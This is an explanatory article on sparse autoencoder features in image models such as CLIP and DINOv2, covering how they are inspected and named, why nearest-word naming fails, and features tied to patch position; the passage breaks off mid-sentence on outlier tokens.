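# Vision dictionary features that resist description in words

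## What a vision dictionary feature is and how it is inspected

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few vectors from a long list. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each vector a feature. A dictionary for an image model usually holds tens of thousands of features. Some are easy to recognise, such as one that is active on dogs' noses and another that is active on sand. People who want to use the dictionary, for instance to find out what a classifier relies on, generally start by naming each feature. This works for the sand feature, but much less well for features that are active along the borders of a picture, on one particular texture or on pixelation.

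The method came to images from language models, where the evidence for a feature is already text. With images, a person or a program has to translate pixels into words, and errors can enter the feature's name at several steps.

### From an image to a set of vectors

Most of these dictionaries describe vision transformers, which first cut an image into equal squares, or patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model flattens each patch's pixel values into a list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the common "Base" size), and adds another learned vector for the patch's position in the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the design, also puts one extra vector at the start of the sequence. This class token, or CLS token, belongs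 to no patch, and its final state serves as the summary of the whole image.

The 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information between all of them, however far apart their patches are. A patch token in a late layer therefore still corresponds to one patch of the image, but the information it contains may come from anywhere in the image.

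The information in these vectors depends on how the model was trained. For CLIP, one of the two model families that recur in this literature, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the N true pairings and lower it for the N² − N false ones. This places images and text in a single space, where a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". The common methods of naming a feature by its nearest word depend on that space.

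The DINO models learn from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network on different crops of the same image and on patches hidden from the student. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. They left text out because captions only approximate what an image contains, so a model that learns from captions may never learn pixel-level detail. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the method up to 7 billion parameters and aligned the model with text only after the main training.

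Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, found a CLIP feature that is active on car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2 they found features for visual parts of an accident, such as crumpled metal, but none for the accident itself. They looked these features up by hand, so the comparison doesn't show how common such features are in either model, but it makes it plausible that a DINO dictionary has more features that are hard to name than a CLIP dictionary does.

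### What the autoencoder optimises

Once the image model has finished training, researchers run a large set of images through the frozen model, record the vectors at one layer and train the SAE to reconstruct them. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used only CLS tokens, which gives features of whole images. Stevens and colleagues used patch tokens, which gives features that can be located within an image. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used both.

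Write x for one recorded vector. The encoder turns it into a list of activations z, with one number per feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns d₁ to dₘ of D are the decoder vectors. Each is a direction in the image model's activation space, and feature i contributes its direction dᵢ in proportion to its activation zᵢ. Training minimises

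L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant λ. The penalty drives most activations to zero. TopK SAEs drop it and simply keep the k largest activations for each input. (The version in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) keeps the k largest in absolute value, so there a feature can also be active with a minus sign.)

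The dictionary has many more features than the activation vectors have dimensions. Lim and colleagues use 49,152 features for vectors of 768 numbers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 32,000 features for DINOv2. Only 8 are active per token, but the dictionary still accounts for over 88% of the variance in the activations.

L includes no words, labels or human judgements, so training settles on whatever directions rebuild the activations while keeping L low. If the activations vary with position in the frame, a direction for "upper left corner" lowers the error just as well as a direction for "dog".

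Researchers who use this method hope that the sparse directions will turn out to be human concepts. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested this with 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three image models and three datasets. Reconstruction was excellent, with R² (the share of variance that the SAE reproduces) between 0.89 and 0.99. To measure how well words capture the features, they gave a language model captions of small image regions, along with a feature's activation in each region. The language model wrote an explanation of the feature and used it to predict activations on further images. The correlation between predicted and true activations, averaged over each SAE's features, was below 0.44 for all 27 SAEs.

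So good reconstruction does little to guarantee that features can be described in words. But the low correlations may also have other causes. The language model worked only from captions, which leave out visual detail, so a feature with an obvious visual pattern could score as badly as one with no pattern. Chiaburu and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much of a low score is due to the features.

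### Images, maps and steering

To inspect a feature without relying on captions, researchers usually start by sorting a dataset by the feature's activation and looking at the top images. Each image has about two hundred patch activations, and papers differ in how they reduce these to the single number needed for ranking. Chiaburu and colleagues average over the patches. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of an image generator, uses only the strongest patch in each image, so that a single image cannot fill the whole panel, and crops the picture around that patch. Averaging favours features that cover much of the frame, while taking the maximum also brings up small details.

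The sand feature is an easy example of how inspection works. Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE on patch tokens from DINOv2, took a photograph with sand in it and selected the sandy patches. They added up each feature's activations over those patches, picked the features with the highest totals and retrieved the images that activate them most. These images suggested that the features represent sand.

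Top-activating images also help researchers avoid reading a hoped-for meaning into a feature. The same group looked in DINOv2 for a counterpart to a "Brazil" feature they had found in CLIP. One candidate was active on their Brazilian pictures, but its top-activating images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were of lamps.

However, the panel's usefulness depends on the dataset. Lim and colleagues found that a feature retrieves a consistent set of images from a new dataset if the concept occurs there. If the concept is absent, the feature still has ten top images, but they activate it weakly or have nothing evident in common.

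An activation map also shows where in an image the feature is active. Lim and colleagues multiply each patch of the image by the feature's activation there, which keeps the active patches visible and darkens the rest. A row of coastal photographs alone doesn't show whether the feature concerns sand, sea or sky, but the map can narrow that down. Stevens and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with the sandy patches and looking for the features that were active on them.

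An activation map is misleading when self-attention has moved the information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, its strongest patch lies on bare floor in the background. They traced the activation back to the input and found that it came from patches showing spilled pills. The feature is active only when a frowning face is also present. To check such tracings, they started from a blank image and pasted in patches one at a time. The patches that the tracing ranked highly restored the activation much better than the patches where the map was brightest. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Mismatches between the map and the cause were rare in early layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22. This figure depends on their own judgement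 of what a mismatch is, but it suggests that maps are a fair guide to most features and a poor one to a minority of abstract features in late layers.

Steering asks what the feature does. Stevens and colleagues encode a vector x, note the error x − x̂ that the SAE makes, change one activation from zᵢ to zᵢ′, decode, and add the error back. Everything but the edited feature cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

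The edit changes the activation only along one decoder vector. The rest of the model then runs on x′, and the experimenters compare the output with the original. For the sand feature, they suppressed its activation in every patch of the photograph and passed the result to a simple classifier that labels each region. The classifier relabeled the "sand" regions as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels of other regions barely changed. In CLIP, they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, and the predicted species became Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

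This is stronger evidence for "sand" than a panel of images, because the direction affects the output where and how we would expect from the name. It does not settle the wording, since we would have expected the same result from "dry, fine-grained ground". Two good examples also don't show how often steering works. To help measure this, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduced metrics for how precisely a CLIP feature steers the output. An experimenter with an image generator can also steer it and look at the picture. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* reports that for many CLIP features, the same explanation covers both what activates the feature and what it produces.

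### Four reasons why a name can fail

The sand feature passes all three inspections and has a one-word name. When a feature has no name or a bad one, it helps to distinguish coherence from describability. A feature is coherent if people or models who have seen some of its top-activating images can recognise new images that fit. It is describable if they can do the same after reading only a description. Experimenters can measure both with forced-choice tests, in which the participant must pick the image that belongs. These informal definitions are enough to separate four cases.

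| Case | Coherent | Describable | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has no common pattern | no | no | leaving it unnamed, or training a better SAE |
| The pattern is visible, but no short text conveys it | yes | no | example images |
| The pattern needs a phrase, and the vocabulary holds single words | yes | yes | longer entries, or free description |
| A fitting word exists, and the naming method picks another | yes | yes | a better method |

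Incoherent features are common in some dictionaries. Lim and colleagues found a large cluster of features that are rarely and only weakly active, and many of them made no sense to a viewer. As a rough indicator, they used label entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over the object classes of its top-activating images. It is zero when all of those images belong to one class. The uninterpretable features had high entropy, but so did a frequently active feature whose images shared a visual style. A filter on label entropy would remove both. Textures and styles occur across object classes, so a check based on object labels will misclassify features that represent them as noise.

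Suppose a feature is active on one specific kind of film grain. Someone who has seen nine of its images can immediately pick out the tenth, but someone who has only read "grainy texture" cannot, because many other images are grainy too. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would not count this feature as interpretable. They treat a feature as a number and a concept as something that a natural-language description picks out, and they call a feature interpretable if its values track a single concept. This definition causes few problems for language models, their main subject, but for images it classes features whose pattern everyone can see and nobody can put into words with features that have no pattern.

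The "blue feathers" feature has a good description, but it takes two words. A vocabulary of single words can offer "blue", which also covers the sky, "feather", which also covers sparrows, or "jay", which leaves out every other blue bird. Han and colleagues mention a "knight in armour" feature, for which the label "knight" would similarly omit the armour. Adding phrases to the vocabulary solves this unless the pattern needs a whole sentence, and there is no sharp line between a pattern that takes a long description and one that no short text conveys.

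In the remaining case, an ordinary word fits the feature, but the person or method naming it misses that word. This could have happened with the DINOv2 feature for lamps, since anyone who had tested it only on pictures of Brazil could have named it after the country. An automatic method can make the same sort of mistake on a larger scale. Fel and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. A method that considers only whole images would probably name such a feature after that object, even though the feature is not active there.

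## Naming a feature by its nearest word

Naming tens of thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually use a program. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so the program can compare a feature's decoder vector directly with the embedding of a word. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) named a whole CLIP dictionary this way in *Discover-then-Name*. They used the names in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that decides by a weighted sum of named concept activations.

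### The rule

Rao and colleagues worked with the final output of a CLIP image encoder, which is one vector of 1,024 numbers per image. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the vectors of a large collection of web images. They then took the 20,000 most common English words and ran each of them through CLIP's text encoder. For every feature, they computed the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and all 20,000 word embeddings, and gave the feature the word with the highest value:

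name(i) = arg max over v in V of cos(dᵢ, T(v))

V is the word list, T(v) is the embedding of the word v, and "arg max" returns the word with the largest cosine. (The paper's formula has arg min, but the surrounding text makes clear that the word with the highest similarity is chosen.) This largest cosine is the feature's alignment score.

This might work because CLIP puts images near their captions. If only one feature is active in a picture, the SAE rebuilds the picture's vector as a multiple of dᵢ, that feature's decoder vector, so dᵢ points to where CLIP would put an image containing only that feature. The decoder vector of a sand feature should therefore lie near the word "sand".

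The rule works for more than objects. Some features with high alignment scores are named "turquoise", "striped", "fog" and "asleep", and the top images for "asleep" show sleepers of several species. But the reasoning assumes that captions mention whatever the feature represents. People who caption photographs write about dogs and beaches but rarely about the left edge of the frame or compression artifacts, so we have little reason to expect a fitting word near a feature of that kind.

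### Why every feature gets a name

The rule returns the best word in the list, however bad the best word is. Take a list of four words and two features, with invented cosines:

| Feature | sand | beach | dog | window | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, active on sandy ground | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.05 | "sand" |
| B, active along the left edge of the frame | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | "window" |

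For feature A, one word has a clearly higher cosine than the rest. Feature B's four cosines are low and almost equal, so none of the words fits, but it is still named "window". Anyone who sees only the names can't tell that one is good and the other is arbitrary.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, adopted the rule, pointed out this weakness and added filters. One requires an alignment score above 0.42, and another requires the best cosine to be more than twice the second best. Feature A passes both, since 0.55 is above 0.42 and 0.55 / 0.24 is about 2.3, while Feature B fails both.

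However, the margin shrinks when the list contains synonyms for a feature's nearest word. If we add "sandy" to the list and its cosine with feature A is 0.50, the ratio for A drops to 1.1, the same as for B, although the feature has not changed. The list that Zaigrajew and colleagues used has this problem, because it consists of the most frequent single words in web captions and includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu".

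When Zaigrajew and colleagues combined all their conditions, 140 of the 6,144 features in one of their SAEs kept a name. In a version with 24,576 features, only 121 did, and none of the designs they tested exceeded 238. The remaining features may still be meaningful. As the researchers note, the list of words is full of near-duplicates and words without a visual meaning, so a good feature can easily fail.

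A threshold also depends on technical choices unrelated to a name's quality. The SAE subtracts an offset b from each vector before encoding it, and one can subtract the same offset from the word embeddings or leave them unchanged. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, the best matches clustered around 0.1 and peaked at 0.15 to 0.2. When they didn't, correct names scored above 0.42. A cutoff of 0.42 would therefore reject every name if the offset is subtracted and accept many if it isn't, even though the best-matching feature was the same either way for over 95% of the words.

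SemanticLens, a tool for labelling the parts of a neural network, gets its cutoff from a comparison. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. It starts from a feature's top-activating images, averages their CLIP embeddings into a vector x̄ᵢ and gives each label t the score

sᵢ(t) = cos(x̄ᵢ, t) − cos(x̄ᵢ, t₀)

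where t₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The subtracted term is the same for every label, so it never changes which label wins. What it adds is a meaningful zero: a positive score means that the label fits the images better than an empty text does. If no label reaches a positive score, the feature stays unnamed. In the toy example, an empty prompt with a cosine of 0.12 would leave feature B with a best score of 0.11 − 0.12 = −0.01, and hence without a name.

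An unnamed feature may still be easy to understand. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues used SemanticLens on the neurons of an image classifier and found several that matter for recognising oxen but matched none of their prepared labels. When they looked at the images that most activated these neurons, they saw Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. English has words for all of these, but nobody had thought to list them as concepts for oxen. The classifier had learned them from its training photographs, where they often appear with oxen.

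Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, applied the same score to SAE features from CLIP, using the class names of a large ImageNet collection as labels. They searched for features that activate strongly but score low on every label, and found some for clip art, video game scenes and US states. So a feature may lack a name because it has no pattern or because the list has no suitable label, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

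### The gap between images and text

Cosines between images and words are low partly because images occupy one cone of CLIP's shared space and texts another. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that two images, or two texts, are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text. CLIP's training allows this because it only requires a photograph of a dog to be closer to its own caption than to other captions, even if all the captions are far away.

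How much does this harm a nearest-word rule? Suppose the gap were a fixed vector g, added to every word embedding. The dot product with a decoder vector would then be

dᵢ · (T(v) + g) = dᵢ · T(v) + dᵢ · g

and the last term is the same for every word. A fixed gap would shift all of a feature's scores together and leave the ranking of the words almost intact (not perfectly, because the cosine also divides by the length of T(v) + g). This would explain why the rule often finds good names in spite of the gap, while absolute thresholds are so fragile. Subtracting an empty prompt should help with the thresholds, since the empty prompt is also a text and lies on the same side of the gap. Zaigrajew and colleagues deal with it earlier in the process: they subtract the average image embedding from all images and the average text embedding from all texts.

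The gap also shows up in the features. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on a mixture of images and captions for four vision-language models, including CLIP, and computed a modality score for each feature:

mᵢ = E_image[zᵢ] / (E_image[zᵢ] + E_text[zᵢ])

E_image[zᵢ] is the feature's average activation over images, and E_text[zᵢ] is its average activation over texts. A score of 1 means only images activate the feature, and 0 means only texts do. In all four models, the scores cluster at these two extremes, and the pattern is even stronger when features are weighted by their average activation.

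Words may still be able to name image features that are active only on images. Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how well each feature's direction separates images from texts. Many did little better than chance, so these directions have almost nothing to do with modality. The one-sidedness comes from the SAE's encoder, which sets everything below some cutoff to zero. Suppose photographs of surfboards typically reach 0.30 before the cutoff is applied and captions about surfboards reach 0.26 (again, invented numbers). If the cutoff is 0.28, the feature is active on the photographs and never on the captions, although their values differ very little.

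The rule in *Discover-then-Name* compares directions without using the encoder, so it can find a good word for a feature that no text activates. However, we can't test a name like "surfboard" for an image-only feature by feeding the word to the SAE, because the feature will stay at zero whether the name is right or wrong.

Papadimitriou and colleagues connect image features to text features rather than to single words. Their "bridge score" for a pair of features multiplies how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. An image feature for surfboards had strong links to a cluster of text features for related descriptions, which the nearest-word rule would reduce to a single word.

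### What people thought of the names

Rao and colleagues also ran a user study. They sorted their 8,192 features by alignment score and drew five at random from each of three groups: the top 2,000, the middle 4,192 and the bottom 2,000. For comparison, they added nine of the CLIP encoder's 1,024 raw outputs, which they named with an older method from Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). For each of these 24 items, 22 respondents saw twelve top-activating images from three datasets, together with the assigned word. They rated on five-point scales whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the word described it.

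Respondents gave features with lower alignment scores lower ratings for both the consistency of their images and the accuracy of their names. The SAE features generally did better than the raw outputs on both questions. The survey opened with examples, including a bad one in which the images had no evident theme and the name was "Specified". A few features had consistent images but an inaccurate name, so the fault was in the naming rule or the word list.

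The study supports using the alignment score as a warning sign, but fifteen features are too few to estimate how many of the 8,192 have bad names. The design may also have exaggerated the link between alignment and consistency. Respondents could see the word while they judged whether the images had something in common, and a good word makes a common theme easier to spot.

People also rate names rather generously. When Oikarinen and Weng asked crowdworkers to rate names from CLIP-Dissect on a five-point scale, the average was 3.57, but names drawn at random from the word list still averaged 2.61.

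In a second test, Rao and colleagues used a dataset of scenes in which people had marked 102 attributes, and took those attributes as the word list. This time they dropped features with a low alignment score and merged those with the same name. For each image, they compared the attributes found by the SAE with the human labels, dividing the number of attributes on both lists by the number on either. The average was 18.3%. Comparing the image directly with each attribute in CLIP, without an SAE, gave 22.0%. Both figures are low, and even after the filtering, using named features was somewhat less accurate than using CLIP directly.

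### What a longer list cures

Some of the bad names are due to words missing from the list. Rao and colleagues looked at pairs of features that had the same name but different images. In one pair named "bridge", one feature was active on arch bridges and the other on suspension bridges. After they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the right phrase. Two "tree" features likewise became "christmas tree" and "tree in field".

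They also removed words from the list. Without "bridge", the two features were named "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge, and Lisbon has a well-known suspension bridge. Without "tree", the other pair were named "ornaments" and "branches".

Wrong names like "lisbon" are harder to notice than "Specified". CLIP has features for places, such as the "Brazil" feature that Stevens and colleagues found, so a feature called "lisbon" seems plausible. If some of the bridges in the top images really are in Lisbon, those images might not reveal the mistake, and only a bridge from somewhere else would.

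Oikarinen and Weng measured how much longer word lists help, using the output units of an ImageNet classifier. Each unit stands for one class, so its correct name is known. They scored each assigned name by its similarity in meaning to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. The average rose from 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words to 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. With the 1,000 class names as the list, the average was 0.97. For the features inside a model, though, nobody knows in advance which words the list should contain.

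In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) used a list of 98,619 words, which combines the 20,000 common words with the first word of every synonym set in WordNet, a large lexical database. Their features are the outputs of a CLIP model they trained from scratch, not of an SAE. The model has 55,296 outputs instead of the usual 768, and setting the negative ones to zero was enough to make the outputs sparse. Training compares images and texts on these outputs, so most of the features are active on both, in contrast to what Papadimitriou and colleagues found for SAEs. Qin and colleagues can therefore name a feature by running the whole list through the text encoder and seeing which words activate it most.

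For most features, the top words matched the top images. But Qin and colleagues found one feature, which they call "British", that is active on pictures of British money, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. They saw the same pattern in many other geographical features. A program that keeps only the top word could name such a feature after a single town. The problem can't be a lack of vocabulary, because "British" is a common word. Another feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips, so either name alone would be incomplete.

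A longer word list makes this method slightly worse for features without any pattern. Such a feature will tend to get a higher score, and perhaps a more specific name that sounds more convincing. The score tends to rise because extra words can raise the highest cosine but never lower it. If decoder vectors and word embeddings were random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the best of 20,000 words would reach a cosine of about 0.13 by chance, and the best of 98,619 about 0.14. Real word embeddings are bunched together, so these figures are only a rough guide.

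### Encoders without text

So far, the decoder vectors and the words have been in the same space. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so there are no word embeddings to compare its decoder vectors with. SAEs on CLIP's inner layers have a similar problem, because the vectors there have not gone through the final projection into the shared space. In these cases, a program has to use images to match features with words. SemanticLens takes the images that activate a feature most strongly and embeds them with CLIP, whichever model the feature belongs to.

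CLIP-Dissect is an earlier solution. Oikarinen and Weng developed it for single neurons, before researchers began to train SAEs on image models. Its predecessor, Network Dissection, required a dataset in which people had labelled the individual pixels, and could find only the concepts that those labels covered. CLIP-Dissect replaces the labels with CLIP similarities, in three steps:

1. Choose a set of unlabelled probe images and a word list. Use CLIP to compute the similarity of every image to every word. This gives a table with one row per image and one column per word.
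2. Run the same images through the model under study and record how active the neuron is on each image, averaged over all positions. This gives one number per image.
3. Compare this list of numbers with each column of the table. The neuron gets the word whose column matches best.

The way of comparing them makes a large difference. With plain cosine similarity, only 15.9% of the output units of the ImageNet classifier got exactly the right class name, even though all the class names were on the list. The best method got 95% right. It uses only the 100 images that activate the neuron most, and scores each word by

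log p(word | top images of this neuron) − λ log p(word)

The first term is high if CLIP gives the word a high probability for these images. The second term, weighted by λ, subtracts how well the word fits the top images of neurons in general, so that a vague word that suits almost any picture isn't chosen.

Oikarinen and Weng also propose a cutoff below which a neuron counts as uninterpretable. They had two evaluators rate names for 500 neurons, giving 1 to a name that fit most of the neuron's top ten images, 0.5 to one that fit about half and 0 to one that fit few. They then chose the lowest cutoff at which the names above it averaged 0.75. Between 20% and 30% of the neurons fell below it, but their names averaged 0.53, so the cutoff removes many usable names together with the bad ones.

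CLIP-Dissect has particular trouble naming simple visual patterns. In the early layers of one classifier, it gave the name "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects the colour blue. The human annotators made the second mistake too. A third neuron is active on white backgrounds, but the name CLIP-Dissect gave it did not mention the background. The method compares whole images with words and ignores where in the image the neuron is active. If most of the striped pictures in the probe set show zebras, the method can hardly distinguish a neuron that is active on the stripes from one that is active on the animal.

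## Features for spatial position and image-wide context

Some features are active on the same rows or columns of the patch grid whatever the picture shows, so their location, which CLIP-Dissect ignores, is all there is to describe. A word list rarely has a fitting entry for such a feature, but a short sentence often describes it completely. Other features respond to the image as a whole, and the patches where they are active may have little to do with why they are active.

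### How position enters a patch vector

Self-attention takes no account of the order of its inputs. Without further information, a vision transformer could not distinguish a photograph from a jumble of the same patches. The learned position vectors of the original design supply this information. With them, the patch in row r and column c enters the first layer as

x = e + p(r, c)

Here e depends on the patch's pixels, while p(r, c) is the same for every image. This is an absolute encoding.

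An SAE without features for p(r, c) would make an error on every patch of every image, so a few position features lower the training loss considerably. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noticed that the learned position vectors form a row-and-column pattern. If p(r, c) is roughly a row vector plus a column vector, 28 features (14 for rows and 14 for columns) can represent all 196 positions, with one of each kind active on each patch.

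Many newer models, including DINOv3, use a rotary encoding instead, and add nothing to the patch vectors. In every layer, attention compares a "query" vector q from one patch with a "key" vector k from another by taking their dot product. A rotary model first rotates both vectors by angles that depend on where their patches are. For patches in rows r₁ and r₂, with R(α) a rotation by the angle α,

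R(αr₁)q · R(αr₂)k = q · R(α(r₂ − r₁))k

and the same holds for columns. Only the difference between the rows affects the result. The model can use "two rows further down", but nothing directly marks a patch as belonging to row five. As there is no fixed vector to reconstruct, we would expect an SAE to learn fewer position features.

### Bands that stay in place

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, compared four models with absolute encodings and four with rotary ones. For each absolute model, they trained an SAE with 3,840 features on the vectors entering the third layer. They then screened the features at each of the 196 grid positions:

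1. Shortlist the features that are, on average, much more active at this position than elsewhere.
2. Average each shortlisted feature's activation over many images, which gives a 14 × 14 map.
3. Compute the map's row selectivity, which is the mean activation of its most active row divided by the mean of the whole grid. Do the same for columns.
4. Keep the feature with the highest row selectivity and the one with the highest column selectivity.

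A feature has a selectivity of 1 if it is equally active everywhere, 7 if it is equally active on only two rows, and 14 if it is active on only one.

The screen could have returned 392 different features, but it returned 20 for a model trained on labelled images and 18, 20 and 24 for the other three, because most positions share their feature with many others. In the first model, nine of the ten row features each cover one or two adjacent rows, nine of the ten column features do the same for columns, and together they tile the grid in order. The average selectivity was 7.2 for rows and 7.9 for columns, about what we would expect from bands of this width.

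An average map is not enough to show that a feature represents position, because photographs often have sky at the top and a sky feature would also have a high average in the top rows. Mannes and colleagues looked at single images and found that a feature was active on the same band in pictures of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano. They also shuffled the patches of an image while leaving the position vectors in place. A sky feature should follow the pieces of sky to their new places, but the position features stayed on their bands.

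The bands are cleaner in some models than in others. In one model, a row feature near the top has a second band near the bottom, and in a DINO model (a predecessor of DINOv2), a column feature is weak and diffuse.

The rotary models had no features of this kind. In the one the researchers screened most thoroughly, no feature at any of five depths had a selectivity above 3.4. In DINOv3, which they screened at one depth, the maximum was 1.8. The averages in the absolute models were between 5.2 and 9.8. However, SAEs are less reliable on rotary models. In one of them, replacing the vectors with their reconstructions noticeably changed how similar neighbouring patches were, so the SAE may have missed something.

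Rotary models represent position in some form. Mannes and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a patch's row or column from its vector at the fifth layer. The classifiers were right 95–100% of the time for patches at the edge of the image, but only 14–56% in the centre. Patches at the edge have neighbours on one side only, which gives the model a reference point.

To test whether the absolute models use their position features, the researchers moved only these features' activations between patches of the same image. As a control, they took the activations from the same patch of another image, which changes their source but not the position they represent. The control lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, while moving them within the image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. In one example, this change made the model classify a coffee pot as a water jug. Discarding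 these features as noise would therefore be a mistake. They don't contain all of the model's information about position, though. When Mannes and colleagues set them to zero but kept the SAE's reconstruction error, a simple classifier could still identify a patch's exact position in 57–93% of cases, depending on the model.

The usual inspection methods work badly for such features. A top-row feature is active on practically every image, so the top-ranked images are separated from the rest by small differences in activation and need not have anything in common. Someone who sees them without activation maps would probably call the feature incoherent, and a filter on label entropy would remove it. Crops around the strongest patch would often show sky or ceilings, so the feature might be named "sky". The nearest word in CLIP's text space would be mostly arbitrary. But the average activation map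 makes the pattern obvious, and "active on the top row" describes it completely. A program could write that description from the map without a language model.

### Position in deeper layers and around objects

The absolute models' SAEs were all trained near the input, but people usually want names for features in later layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers all layers of a classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, with 6,600 features that the researchers annotated by hand. They also searched the classifier automatically for position features. In early layers, these features are active on particular rows, columns or single patches. Those in deeper layers are more diffuse, but together they still cover the grid.

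Fel and colleagues measured a similar change in DINOv2. They trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position from its vector at each layer. The predictions were accurate up to layer 8 and then became much worse. The directions the classifiers relied on also spanned fewer and fewer dimensions, until only about two were left in the final layers, roughly a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

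With only two dimensions, "second row from the top" is a value on the vertical axis rather than a direction of its own. Since activations in this SAE can't be negative, an axis needs two features, one for each end. This may explain why the three features in the same dictionary that are active across the entire dataset represent left, right and bottom. "Active on the left" is a fair description of such a feature, but a complete one would also state how the activation changes across the image.

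Fel and colleagues found more position features by computing a "footprint" for each feature, its average activation at every token over 1.4 million images. They took the entropy of each footprint, which is low if the activation is concentrated on a few tokens. Most features had high entropy, but some were active only on the left or only at the bottom. They point out that biases in the photographs could produce the same result as a position encoding. The patch-shuffling test would help distinguish the two.

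Other features depend on position relative to an object. One of the 6,600 annotated features, in the classifier's fourth layer, is active on the left side of an object. The annotators traced it back to sharp position features in the first layer, which combine into a broader one in the second that feeds into the "left side" feature. If a word list described this feature as "left", readers would probably take it to mean the left of the picture. The phrase "active on the left side of objects" avoids this problem.

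Features for object outlines are a larger family. Fel and colleagues ranked DINOv2's features by their importance for segmentation, the task of dividing an image into labelled regions. The top 50 are all active along the contours of objects, such as animals' ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. A panel of such images looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts without maps of where the feature is active. The maps suggest an ordinary word, such as "outline" or "silhouette", but the same word would fit dozens of features. Their decoder vectors are also more similar to each other than usual, so a nearest-word rule would probably give many of them the same name. To distinguish them, a description has to add which part of the outline each feature covers or what sort of object it responds to.

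The patch grid can also affect when a feature is active. One first-layer feature in the annotated set detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies well within a patch. When the same corner is split across several patches, the feature is inactive. The label "L-shaped corner" would therefore be wrong for every corner that crosses a patch boundary, but a longer description could include this condition.

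Some spatial features are hard to describe because people don't easily notice the pattern. In the middle layers, the annotators found features for the space between two objects and for vanishing points, which took considerable effort to interpret. Both the researchers and 16 participants from outside the field generally rated features in the middle layers as less interpretable than those in early or late layers. Someone who notices the spatial pattern can describe it in a few words, but a quick look at the top images may not be enough to find it.

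### Features that jump when the crop moves

In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens have unusually long vectors. These outlier tokens tend to appear in uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds. Earlier studies found that they lose much of the detail of their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. If such a token falls on an empty wall, a feature that is active on it would highlight that spot in an activation map even though the feature is unrelated to walls.

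Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) developed a test for this in *Beyond Semantics*. They enlarge an image slightly and cut out two crops, the second shifted one patch down and one patch to the right. On a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the position of these patches in the frame and a thin strip of surroundings differ.

They first applied this to the CLS token's attention to the patches. They compared maps using the earth mover's distance (EMD), which treats each map as a pile of sand with a total mass of 1 and measures the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn one pile into the other. In the smallest of three CLIP models, attention to ordinary tokens moved by 2.5 patches on average and attention to outlier tokens by 5.4. In DINOv2, the figures were 0.6 and 7.0. Outlier tokens therefore appear in quite different places when the crop moves by a single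 patch.

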